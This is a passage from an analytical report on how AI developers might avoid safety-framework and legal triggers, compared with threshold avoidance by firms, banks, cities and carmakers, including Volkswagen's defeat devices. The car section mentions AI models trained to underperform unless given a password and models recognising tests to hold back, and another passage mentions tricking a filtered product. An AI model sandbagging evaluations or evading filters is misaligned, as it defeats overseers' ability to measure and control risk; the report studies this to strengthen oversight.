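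Google's explanation would be reasonable for a small trial meant to collect feedback, but it is weak for a release open to everybody, because the label did not change how many people could misuse the model. By Google's account, though, the label delayed only the report and not the tests. Nobody has shown that Google avoided a safeguard this way.

OpenAI had a better argument for launching GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025. The company said the model beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, especially in programming, but was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch story carried by AllSides (2025). Nolan reports that OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. If a company has already assessed a stronger model and protected it properly, a weaker one adds little danger.

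The argument has two gaps. A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous skill, and GPT-4.1 was best at programming, which hacking draws on. The frontier also advances, so a model that needed a report one year may not need one the next, although it can do just as much harm. OpenAI's framework partly covers both gaps, because it applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, whatever the company calls it.

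In 2026 Anthropic gave "preview" a stricter meaning. From April it supplied Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot, but not to the public. Developers covered by SB 53 have also had less freedom in how they use the word "frontier" since January 2026, when the law, which defines the term, took effect.

### Use inside the company

Rules that take effect at release do little about earlier dangers. A thief can steal an unreleased model, and a company can use one to speed up its own research or let it act on the company's systems. Anthropic's unreleased models raised METR's October estimate of the company's acceleration.

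Anthropic's policy covers internal use, but the company decides when the publication deadline starts. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. If staff used such a model heavily for three months before anyone made that determination, the analysis could appear four months after heavy use began. The policy's one firmer test requires Anthropic's risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

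OpenAI's framework for its legal duties covers its released models and, "in some cases," internal models, for the risk that they might get around human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies to agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. The public does not automatically see these summaries.

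The break-in at Hugging Face shows how an honest mistake can open the same gap. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, the company was not monitoring the unreleased model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule still depends on someone correctly judging how capable a model is, which OpenAI failed to do before the break-in.

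The best remedy is to attach duties to events before release. In September OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and outside release. If a duty begins with training, a developer cannot escape it by delaying a launch, but it could still dispute which runs are "frontier".

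### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers needed to define which models to regulate without relying on a developer's opinion of its own model, so they used the number of operations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds determine which developers must have a framework and report on it, so a developer below them has no legal duty to state any capability triggers.

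Both laws count computing power used outside the first training run. California includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, and the EU also includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold simply by splitting its training into stages.

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training more efficiently. Anthropic's policy gives a threefold gain in efficiency each year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and one month. By then, both laws would have stopped covering new models with that ability.

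Developers can also use the computing power when people run the model, which neither law counts as training. This can greatly improve the model's abilities, as AISI's hacking tests with bigger token budgets showed. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, transfers much of the large model's ability with far less computing power.

All three methods save money whether or not a law exists, so a capable model below the threshold is not evidence that its developer was avoiding the law. The leading developers' largest models are unlikely to stay below it, because outside estimates already put GPT-4, released in 2023, above 10²⁵ operations. The thresholds matter more for smaller models and for companies some way behind the leaders.

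Nobody seems to have shown that AI models bunch just beneath either threshold. This would be difficult to show, because most developers keep their compute figures secret and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model estimated at 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. Economists who look for bunching in other industries usually have exact figures for many products, whereas only a few companies train models near 10²⁶ operations.

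The EU has a partial safeguard, since the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ operations. California's definition of which companies to cover is still open to revision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists it among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. Since New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, a poorly chosen definition could spread to other states.

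### One model, two products

Scoping a release can also be a good way to meet an obligation. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale. It passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, which is not capable enough to complete the riskiest ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests.

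Mythos has some of these safeguards removed, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They have a strong reason to want it, since users of the earlier preview reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot.

Here, unlike in the Gemini case, the name reflects a real difference in what the public can do. Anthropic also openly states that the model is dangerous. The split lowers the commercial cost of that admission, because the company can sell its strongest model to almost everyone and most sessions are unaffected. In the payoff model, C falls, which weakens the incentive to avoid a finding.

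The arrangement depends on the filter and the vetting. A user who tricks Fable into answering directly reaches the same model that the vetted customers use, and a vetted customer may have a careless or dishonest employee. Anthropic also decides who qualifies, and it earns money from each approval. Since October 2024, its policy has allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the intensive attack exercises it required for general release when the model is used by trusted users or its own staff. That makes sense for a hospital defending its network, but it also gave the company's own use a lighter standard.

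### Why timing rarely proves motive

A developer could also bring a release forward so that it comes before a new rule takes effect. The EU's AI Act offered an unusually clear opportunity, because it gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August, when launching a week earlier would have given it two more years to comply. A company determined to avoid the rule would probably have launched earlier, although OpenAI may not have been ready.

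A release just before a rule takes effect is weak evidence that the developer was trying to avoid the rule. If a developer launches a model every 60 days and the rule's date is unrelated to its plans, the chance that a launch falls in the two weeks before that date is 14 in 60, or 23%. With four such dates in a year, the chance that a launch falls in the two weeks before at least one of them is about 65%. Developers also choose launch dates to answer a rival, to suit a conference or because the model is ready, and they seldom publish the reason.

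Planning documents would be better evidence than release dates, especially if they showed that managers moved a release date after a rule was announced and cut testing to meet the new date. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company describes a model the same way to everyone. Google told customers that Gemini 2.5 Pro led the field and told people asking for a safety report that it was experimental. Both statements can be true, but together they are harder for Google to explain than the release date.

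A pattern of launches just before risk reports could also suggest deliberate timing. Since July 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have only had to cover its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this makes it easier to be thorough without having to add recent changes at short notice. But the report can leave out a model launched between that date and publication. If the reports came every four months and used the full 30 days, about a quarter of Anthropic's launches would fall in that period by chance. Launch and report dates are public, so anyone can check whether the share over several years is much higher.

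## How firms behave at regulatory thresholds in other industries

One developer's launch dates and labels rarely prove why it acted. In other industries, thousands of firms face the same cutoff, so economists can detect avoidance without knowing any single firm's motives. They look for bunching, an unusual cluster of firms or products just on the side of a regulatory threshold where compliance costs less.

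### Measuring bunching

The number of firms usually falls smoothly as firm size increases. Without a rule that starts at 50 employees, there is no reason for far more firms to have 49 employees than 50. Economists test whether such a rule changes behaviour by fitting a curve to firms well away from the threshold, extending it across the threshold and comparing it with the actual counts. If firms are avoiding the rule, there will be more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

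French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a profit-sharing plan, a health and safety committee, and a works council, which represents staff in dealings with management. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), used tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and concentrated on about 200,000 manufacturers. They found more firms than a smooth size distribution would predict from about 46 employees, then a sharp drop at 50. The distribution became smooth again only at about 59. The United States had no such bulge below 50.

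Away from the threshold, the number of French manufacturers of a given size is inversely proportional to that size raised to the power 1.8. If 100 firms had 40 employees, we would expect 69 to have 49 employees (100 × (40/49)^1.8) and 48 to have 60. Above the gap, the real counts follow a curve of the same shape that is about 9% lower, so only about 44 firms have 60 employees. The curve is lower because the rule also raises the cost of each employee at these larger firms, so they employ fewer people.

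Turning the 9% into a cost requires an assumption about how quickly extra workers become less useful. If output grows with the workforce raised to the power 0.8, the rule multiplies the cost of labour by

0.913^(−(1 − 0.8)/(1.8 − 1)) = 0.913^(−0.25) ≈ 1.023

which is the same as a 2.3% tax on wages. Replacing 0.8 with 0.5 gives 5.9%, and replacing it with 0.9 gives 0.7%. The data are therefore much better evidence that the rule changes the pattern of firm sizes than of how much it costs. On the main estimate, a firm takes on an extra cost of about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage when it hires its fiftieth employee, and nearly €14,000 a year by the time it has 59. Garicano and colleagues (2017), in *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, stress that this does not make the rules excessive, because the estimate leaves out their benefits to the public.

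Firms with exactly 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size from one year to the next. About 12% did, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52.

A firm near a threshold can change the thing the rule measures, the measurement, or the timing. The French counts alone can't show which of these happened.

### Changing the thing itself

Some American companies kept themselves small to avoid an audit requirement. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) makes listed companies assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. Between 2003 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009)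 found that some companies stayed below that line by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares held by outsiders.

They also published more bad news, which lowers the share price and therefore the float, helping a company stay below the threshold. Managers usually want a higher share price, so this suggests that some of them disliked the requirement a great deal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that compliance costs were 19% higher for companies subject to the full requirements than for exempt ones. Its sample of 96 companies was not representative, but audit costs generally rose when a company lost its exemption.

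Firms can also respond to a threshold by doing something they would otherwise avoid. American companies must notify the government of a large merger and wait before completing it. The law exempts small deals from notification, but an anticompetitive merger is illegal whatever its size. Congress originally exempted deals worth less than $10–15 million, and an amendment raised the threshold to $50 million in 2001.

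*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses this change to study the effect of reduced antitrust scrutiny on mergers. Wollmann compared trends among newly exempt deals and deals whose treatment had not changed, since a general merger boom would have affected both. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to the reduced scrutiny.

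Stapp's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objected that more mergers between competitors do not necessarily mean less competition, which the study did not measure. Later research, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), partly answers this objection by finding that firms manipulated deals to avoid review, that prices rose afterwards, and that the share values of the buyers' competitors also rose. Competitors would normally lose from a merger that only made the buyer more efficient, so their gains suggest that the mergers weakened competition.

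The merger study shows how firms' conduct changed when the threshold moved, rather than measuring bunching, so it is closer to the case of an AI developer rewriting a threshold. It also shows the weakness of using size as a proxy for danger, which compute thresholds for AI share. Wollmann points out in *How to Get Away with Merger*, which is about American dialysis providers, that a seemingly insignificant merger can do substantial harm in a segmented industry.

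### Changing the measurement

Carmakers have a strong incentive to improve a fuel-economy rating by a tiny amount. Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon pays nothing, while one rated at 22.4 pays $1,000. Over 12,000 miles the better car saves its owner about 2.4 gallons of fuel. Window labels round the rating to a whole number, which creates another cutoff. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under both policies. (A notch is a point where a small change in behaviour causes a sudden change in a tax or subsidy.)

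A carmaker can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon by improving the car or by preparing it better for the test, and the rating doesn't show which it did. Similarly, a score just under an AI trigger doesn't show whether it reflects the model's capability or the way the developer ran the test.

In France, much of the apparent shrinking may have been under-reporting. The spike at 49 employees appears in tax returns, where employers declare their own headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated headcount from payroll records, which employers must file for every worker, with heavy fines for errors. Using the same definition of size as the tax returns, they found no spike.

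They then compared each firm's two figures for 2002 to 2015. Only 10–20% of firms declared the correct number, so honest mistakes were common. But the share declaring too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, by two among those with 51, and so on. Careless bookkeeping wouldn't produce that pattern. The jump implies that roughly one in five firms just above the threshold under-reported because of it.

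Under-reporting also helped firms avoid having to set up a works council. The share of firms with a council jumped from around 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but practically not at all when the real headcount did. By law the obligation depends on a measure of real headcount that is hard to calculate and isn't published, so a trade union looking for firms without a council could usually see only the declared figure. Tax inspectors had little interest in that figure because it did not affect the firm's tax.

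Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting by firms mattered much. They pointed to fines and prison sentences for lying, and to the 2,190 inspectors France employed in 2009, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. Firms just below the threshold also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer, about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650. They thought firms had no reason to misreport those figures.

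However, a firm with 51 workers that declares 49 will appear to invest 4% more per worker even if it reports its investment honestly, so the investment evidence is weak. The evidence of longer hours is stronger because it comes from payroll records. Garicano and colleagues also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, which still showed a jump at 50, though a less clear one. Some firms probably did hold back from hiring, but false headcounts seem to explain most of the spike. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast afterwards as those that did not, which would be surprising if they were really holding themselves below 50.

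Banks provide evidence about how firms measure their own risk when there is no threshold. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders, not depositors, bear the losses. The required amount rises with the riskiness of the loans, which many large banks estimate with their own models under international rules. Any reduction in measured risk saves the bank money, so banks have no threshold to cluster below. Researchers can instead compare the banks' estimates with how many borrowers later default.

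In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans from Germany and found that banks systematically under-reported risk. Banks with more to gain from under-reporting did it more. An earlier version of the paper found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates, so if a bank predicted a 2% default rate, the actual rate would be 2.5–3%.

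Honest modelling errors could also make estimates too low, especially if a recession followed, but they should not grow with the bank's reward for making them. The earlier version also found that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than the models implied. This is unusually good evidence because the interest rates reflect what the banks themselves believed about the risk.

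In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as leverage ratios, which limit a bank's total lending relative to its capital, regardless of the risk its models estimate. These rules treat safe and risky loans alike but are much harder to manipulate.

### Changing the timing

Some American air quality monitors run every day, but others run only once every three, six or 12 days on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study the six-day schedule and found that the air was significantly dirtier on unmonitored days. Zou traced the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city risked breaking the federal standard.

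Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. Nobody had to falsify a reading to understate pollution, because the monitored days were not typical. The question was still open when the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the environmental regulator's internal watchdog, examined whether intermittent monitoring had led to under-reported pollution.

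Someone can also switch a monitor off when it should be running. Monitors often miss readings for innocent reasons, so a gap alone doesn't prove that anyone did this. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) uses pollution alerts to tell deliberate gaps from innocent ones. Local governments issue these alerts when they forecast bad air, so an alert shows what the people running the monitors expected. If monitors record fewer readings on alert days, chance is an unlikely explanation.

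An air pollution monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% fewer readings on days with pollution alerts. The same test, applied to more than 1,300 monitors across the country, found clusters of monitors with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. Most places showed no sign of deliberately skipped readings, even though the rules tolerated missing data everywhere.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers share two features with these firms. The first is that they measure themselves. French employers declared their own headcounts and German banks estimated their own risks, much as developers test their own models. In each case, the firm's obligations depended on the figure it reported. A French firm that had 52 workers but declared 49 often had no works council. Similarly, an AI model that has passed a trigger will have no extra safeguards if its developer concludes that it is below the trigger.

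Crossing a threshold can also bring a sudden jump in cost. French firms seem to have reacted to a cost of a few thousand euros a year, while tripping an AI trigger can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Avoidance may not be proportionally more common among AI developers, though. A French firm that under-reported its workforce ran little risk because hardly anyone checked the number. Thousands of curious users can examine a leading developer's released models, and its staff may leak information. Its unreleased models get much less outside scrutiny.

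Firms do not always avoid thresholds. Economists are more likely to study a threshold where they can already see a cluster of firms, which makes avoidance look more universal than it is. Garicano and colleagues cite research on Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found thresholds had relatively little effect on the overall pattern of firm sizes. They suggest that patchy enforcement, overlapping rules or poor data might explain this.

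Researchers can't run a bunching test on AI triggers, mainly because there are too few models. Suppose ten models come close to a threshold, and without avoidance each is equally likely to end up above or below it. Eight or more would end up below by chance about 5.5% of the time, so a researcher using the usual 5% standard would need to see at least nine. If avoidance put 70% of such models below the threshold, the researcher would still miss it about 85% of the time. With 500 firms near a threshold, a researcher would almost certainly detect a tendency that strong, and even 275 or more firms below it would occur by chance only a little over 1% of the time.

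Capability is also harder to measure than headcount. No agreed scale measures how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, and every developer words its triggers differently. Even where a trigger is a number, measurements may be too uncertain to reveal clustering below it. Garicano and colleagues show that when the typical error in firm size reaches about 65% upwards or 40% downwards, the bulge of firms just below 50 employees becomes almost impossible to see. Outside estimates of training compute are no more precise, so they would hide a similar cluster even among thousands of models.

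AI models are also one-off products. Researchers could watch the same French firm stay at 49 employees for two years, but a developer replaces its model within months and may also change the tests and the wording of the trigger, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Other methods from these studies need only one developer, provided that it has made enough decisions or left enough records.

| How researchers detected avoidance | Where it worked | An equivalent for AI |
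|---|---|---|
| A second measurement that the firm does not control | Payroll records, satellites | Outsiders retest the same model with strong elicitation |
| A forecast compared with the outcome | Bank loans | Compare the developer's finding with what users get the model to do in the following months |
| Conduct when the measurement counts, compared with conduct when it does not | Air on monitored and unmonitored days | Compare the effort spent on tests that can trip a trigger with the effort spent on tests that advertise the model |
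| Conduct before and after a rule changes | Merger notification | Apply the old and new wording of a trigger to the same model |
| The firm's private expectations | Air quality alerts, interest rates on loans | Compare internal forecasts of a model's abilities with the reported result |

The last comparison would reveal the most about motive, because it could show that a developer expected a high score and then accepted a low one without investigating. It is also the hardest for outsiders to make, since developers rarely publish their forecasts, whereas cities announce their air quality alerts. Outsiders can compare a finding with later use without the developer's help, but only for models that the public can use. That comparison also takes months, during which a model past the trigger would be on sale without the safeguards.

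## Car emissions tests: cheating and tuning for the test cycle

There is an unusually full record of outsiders comparing cars' official test results with their performance on the road. In the official test, a laboratory puts a new model on rollers and runs it through a test cycle, a fixed and published sequence of speeds and stops. Carmakers know the conditions in advance. Some have cheated by installing software that recognises the test and changes how the engine behaves. Many more have lawfully tuned their cars to do well under the known conditions. Both practices make the official figure look better than the car's performance on the road.

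### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, where regulators were tightening the limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and damage the lungs. The engineers found that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how they cheated instead. Their software ran the emissions controls fully only when it detected one of the published test cycles. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. American law bans such software as a "defeat device". Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with it in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and advertised them as "clean diesel".

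The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, funded the study that exposed the software. It wanted to use American diesels to convince European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000, a little over a third of the budget the team had proposed (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

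For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

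The California Air Resources Board then ran the first two cars through the standard laboratory test. Both passed easily, emitting about half and just over a third of the permitted amount. The team had already checked the cars for faults and found none. The engines were also warm on the road, so they should have polluted less there than in the laboratory test, which began with a cold start. Thompson and colleagues still warned against generalising from three cars, which they called only A, B and C in their summary. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars.

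Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove cheating, and Volkswagen took advantage of that. For about 18 months, regulators tested the cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees supplied data that pointed to innocent technical faults. In 2014 the engineers also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, which helped it tell a car on test rollers from one on a road. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold, presenting the update as a fix for emissions and durability problems.

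Volkswagen engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator on 3 September 2015. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation on 18 September, and a week later it announced that it would screen for defeat devices from then on, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The $20 billion total is about $34,000 per car. A carmaker that earned an extra $3,000 on each car would have come out ahead only if its chance of having to pay was below about 9%. Volkswagen also had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to catch it.

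### The truck engines of 1998

American regulators had dealt with a similar case 17 years earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) says that seven companies, with 95% of the American market for heavy diesel engines, had sold about 1.3 million engines containing defeat devices. The engines met the limits on the EPA's 20-minute test, but software changed their settings during highway driving, when they emitted up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The EPA found the problem when it tested one company's engine in 1997.

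The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, mostly on cleaner engines, but the civil penalty was only $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine. They denied breaking the law. According to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*, they said the EPA had known about their designs. Cheating can be hard to distinguish from tuning because any electronic engine control adjusts to speed and load, so regulators have to show that a particular adjustment defeats the emissions controls.

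One of the seven, Cummins, reached a $1.675 billion settlement a quarter of a century later over defeat devices in Ram pickup trucks. The EPA said it found the devices through testing it began after the Volkswagen scandal, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024). The 1998 penalty evidently did not permanently deter the company.

### Tuning for Europe's fuel test

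European carmakers made large cuts in their cars' carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions on paper without using defeat devices. A car's CO₂ emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so its official CO₂ figure also measures its fuel use. In 2007 the European Commission proposed a limit on the average official figure of the new cars each company sells, and the limit became fully binding in 2015. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a company whose cars matched the 2007 average would have owed a penalty of €1,280 per car, when the average car price was €22,250.

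The laboratory has to set its rollers to imitate air and tyre drag. Carmakers supplied the settings, and independent organisations that measured the drag got higher values. The rules also left tolerances that carmakers could use. Air conditioning and entertainment systems stayed off during the test, and systems that switch off the engine when the car stops saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

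*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz et al., 2019) compared official emissions figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. The records came from drivers' own logs, company fuel cards, surveys and magazine tests. Real emissions exceeded the official figure by about 8% for cars from 2001 and 39% for cars from 2017.

Estimates of the gap vary with the data, but all show that it grew several times over and reached roughly 40%. Estimates for 2017 ranged from 29% to 48%, partly because company cars spend more time at high speed. An earlier edition, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), put the gap at 42% for 2015. A later ICCT series shows it rising from 4% in 2001 to a peak of about 37% in 2016.

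As a result, official figures overstated Europe's progress. Between 2001 and 2017 the official average fell by 51 grams of CO₂ per kilometre, from 170 to 119. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the real average fell by only 19 grams, from 182 to 163. By that estimate, about 63% of the reported improvement did not occur in real driving.

Drivers' habits don't explain this well. The gap tended to jump when a company redesigned a model and could prepare it for the test again. It also grew faster in the EU than in the United States or Japan, according to ICCT (2017). Tietge and colleagues cite separate studies that attribute more than a third of the gap to the drag settings and more than half to tolerances and other flexibilities in the laboratory, though these estimates may overlap. New equipment such as air conditioning accounts for a smaller share.

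### How much was gaming, and who gained

The economists James Sallee and Mathias Reynaert tried to isolate the effect of the policy using the records of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. Their summary for the Cato Institute, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, reports a small and fairly stable gap between rated and actual fuel use for cars made before 2007. The gap then climbed steeply, to more than 50% for 2014 models. They conclude that about 65% of the fuel savings recorded since the policy began were false.

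Reynaert's own study, which covers 1998 to 2011, finds that official emissions fell by 14% after the announcement and that companies did not switch to selling smaller cars. Officially, technology was improving twice as fast as before. Only 30% of the extra improvement showed up on the road, and Reynaert counts the other 70% as gaming. The two estimates are not independent, because both use the Dutch fuel records. The agreement with the ICCT figures is more reassuring, since those use data from many countries.

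In Reynaert's simulation of the car market, the policy cut real emissions by 5%, short of its 18% target. Reynaert argues that stricter enforcement would have cost buyers and carmakers more, because the companies would have needed expensive technology, but would have made the policy worthwhile overall. The countries responsible for enforcement were often where the companies built their cars, and they were slow to detect or respond to the gaming.

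The carmakers gained by avoiding some of the cost of cleaner technology. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, find that buyers also gained, even when the ratings fooled them. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap between rated and actual fuel use costs an average driver about €400 a year. But gaming the test kept prices lower and let buyers avoid the less appealing cars that honest compliance would have forced on them. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the effect on prices was about ten times the loss from choosing a car on false information.

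The losers were mostly people other than the car's buyer and seller. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming a ton of CO₂ does $40 of damage. Governments that taxed cars by their official emissions also lost revenue. Honest carmakers lost too, because they had to spend more to reach the same official figure. According to the economists' summary, a policy of this kind roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming when all its rivals are honest.

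### Three reforms and the gap after each

The EU replaced the laboratory cycle, added tests on the road, and then began recording the fuel use of cars in service.

The new cycle applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) measured its effect using fuel logs that German drivers keep on a website. Among cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% against the old test and 8% against the new one. Because the cars were from the same year, most of the difference came from a more realistic test and very little from cleaner cars. The table gives the main results.

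| Cars | Official test | Road figure from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel, 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | 37% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2018 | Old | Drivers' logs | 30% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2018 | New | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2023 | New | Drivers' logs | 12% |
| Petrol and diesel, 2023 | New | On-board monitors | 19% |
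| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | New | On-board monitors | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 | New | On-board monitors | 401% |

The gap against the new test grew by half in five years, although it appears from drivers' logs to have levelled off in 2024. A better test therefore restored most of the lost accuracy at once, then began to lose some of it.

Testing on the road became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019. It makes cheating harder, because software that recognises a fixed sequence of speeds is little use when every journey is different. But the reform covers nitrogen oxides, not fuel use, so the fuel gap doesn't measure how well it worked. The reform may have had an indirect effect on the gap. The gap stopped growing after 2015, and Tietge and colleagues suggest that closer scrutiny after the Volkswagen scandal might have deterred further tuning. Their other explanations are that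 companies had already met their 2015 targets, that they may have used up the old test's loopholes, and that buyers were turning away from diesels, which have larger gaps.

Since 2021 every new EU car with a combustion engine has had to carry a device that records its fuel use and distance. Garages and inspectors collect the data, and some cars send it to the manufacturer. Díaz and colleagues used records from about 8 million cars and found a gap between on-road and official fuel use of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The drivers' logs showed a gap 5 to 7 percentage points smaller, probably because they mostly cover private cars, while about 60% of new European cars are company cars. The European Environment Agency has since published data on 9.9 million vehicles.

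The monitors were most useful for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. Their official emissions figure depends on a formula that greatly overestimates how much people drive on the battery, so a carmaker can benefit without tuning anything. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, from the European campaign group T&E, puts real emissions for 2024 models at 145 grams per kilometre, compared with an official 24.

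The EU can use this evidence to adjust the rule. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that the EU plans to correct the formula in 2027, though carmakers want the correction cancelled. The European Commission must also assess whether to tighten a company's target from 2030 if the gap between its cars' real and official emissions grows. Until such corrections apply, compliance still depends on the official figures. Between 2018 and 2023, the official emissions of new cars with engines, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%, while their real emissions fell by 1%.

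### What the car record suggests about AI tests

An AI model that hid a dangerous ability only during tests would be like a car with a defeat device. Researchers have shown that this is possible by training models to underperform unless given a password. A model might also learn to recognise a test and hold back without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. But the public disputes over Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's tests have been about things much closer to tuning: how hard testers tried, how the company interpreted the results and how it worded the rule.

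Tuning a car for the test takes work, since engineers have to find every tolerance that the test allows. An AI developer can get a convenient result with less effort by leaving out elicitation steps. This is also harder to prove, since an omitted step leaves less evidence than a specially prepared car.

Carmakers also had less control over their tests than AI developers do. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains, but public authorities write the test and set the limit. European carmakers controlled little more than the details of the test, but that was enough to produce reported improvements that mostly did not appear on the road. An AI developer that chooses the tests, the limit and the standard of evidence has more room to tune, although critics read its reports closely.

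Customers are unlikely to correct the problem in either industry. People who bought tuned cars mostly benefited. Customers of an AI model that stays below its trigger get it sooner and with fewer refusals, and the people misuse would harm have no say in the sale.

### Where the comparison fails

Road tests work because emissions are a physical quantity. Anyone with a portable analyser can measure nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre, the same units as the legal limit. Road measurements vary with the driver, the weather and the hills, but averaging over thousands of cars removes much of this variation. The ICCT's 15 sources gave different estimates of the fuel gap, but all showed it growing over time.

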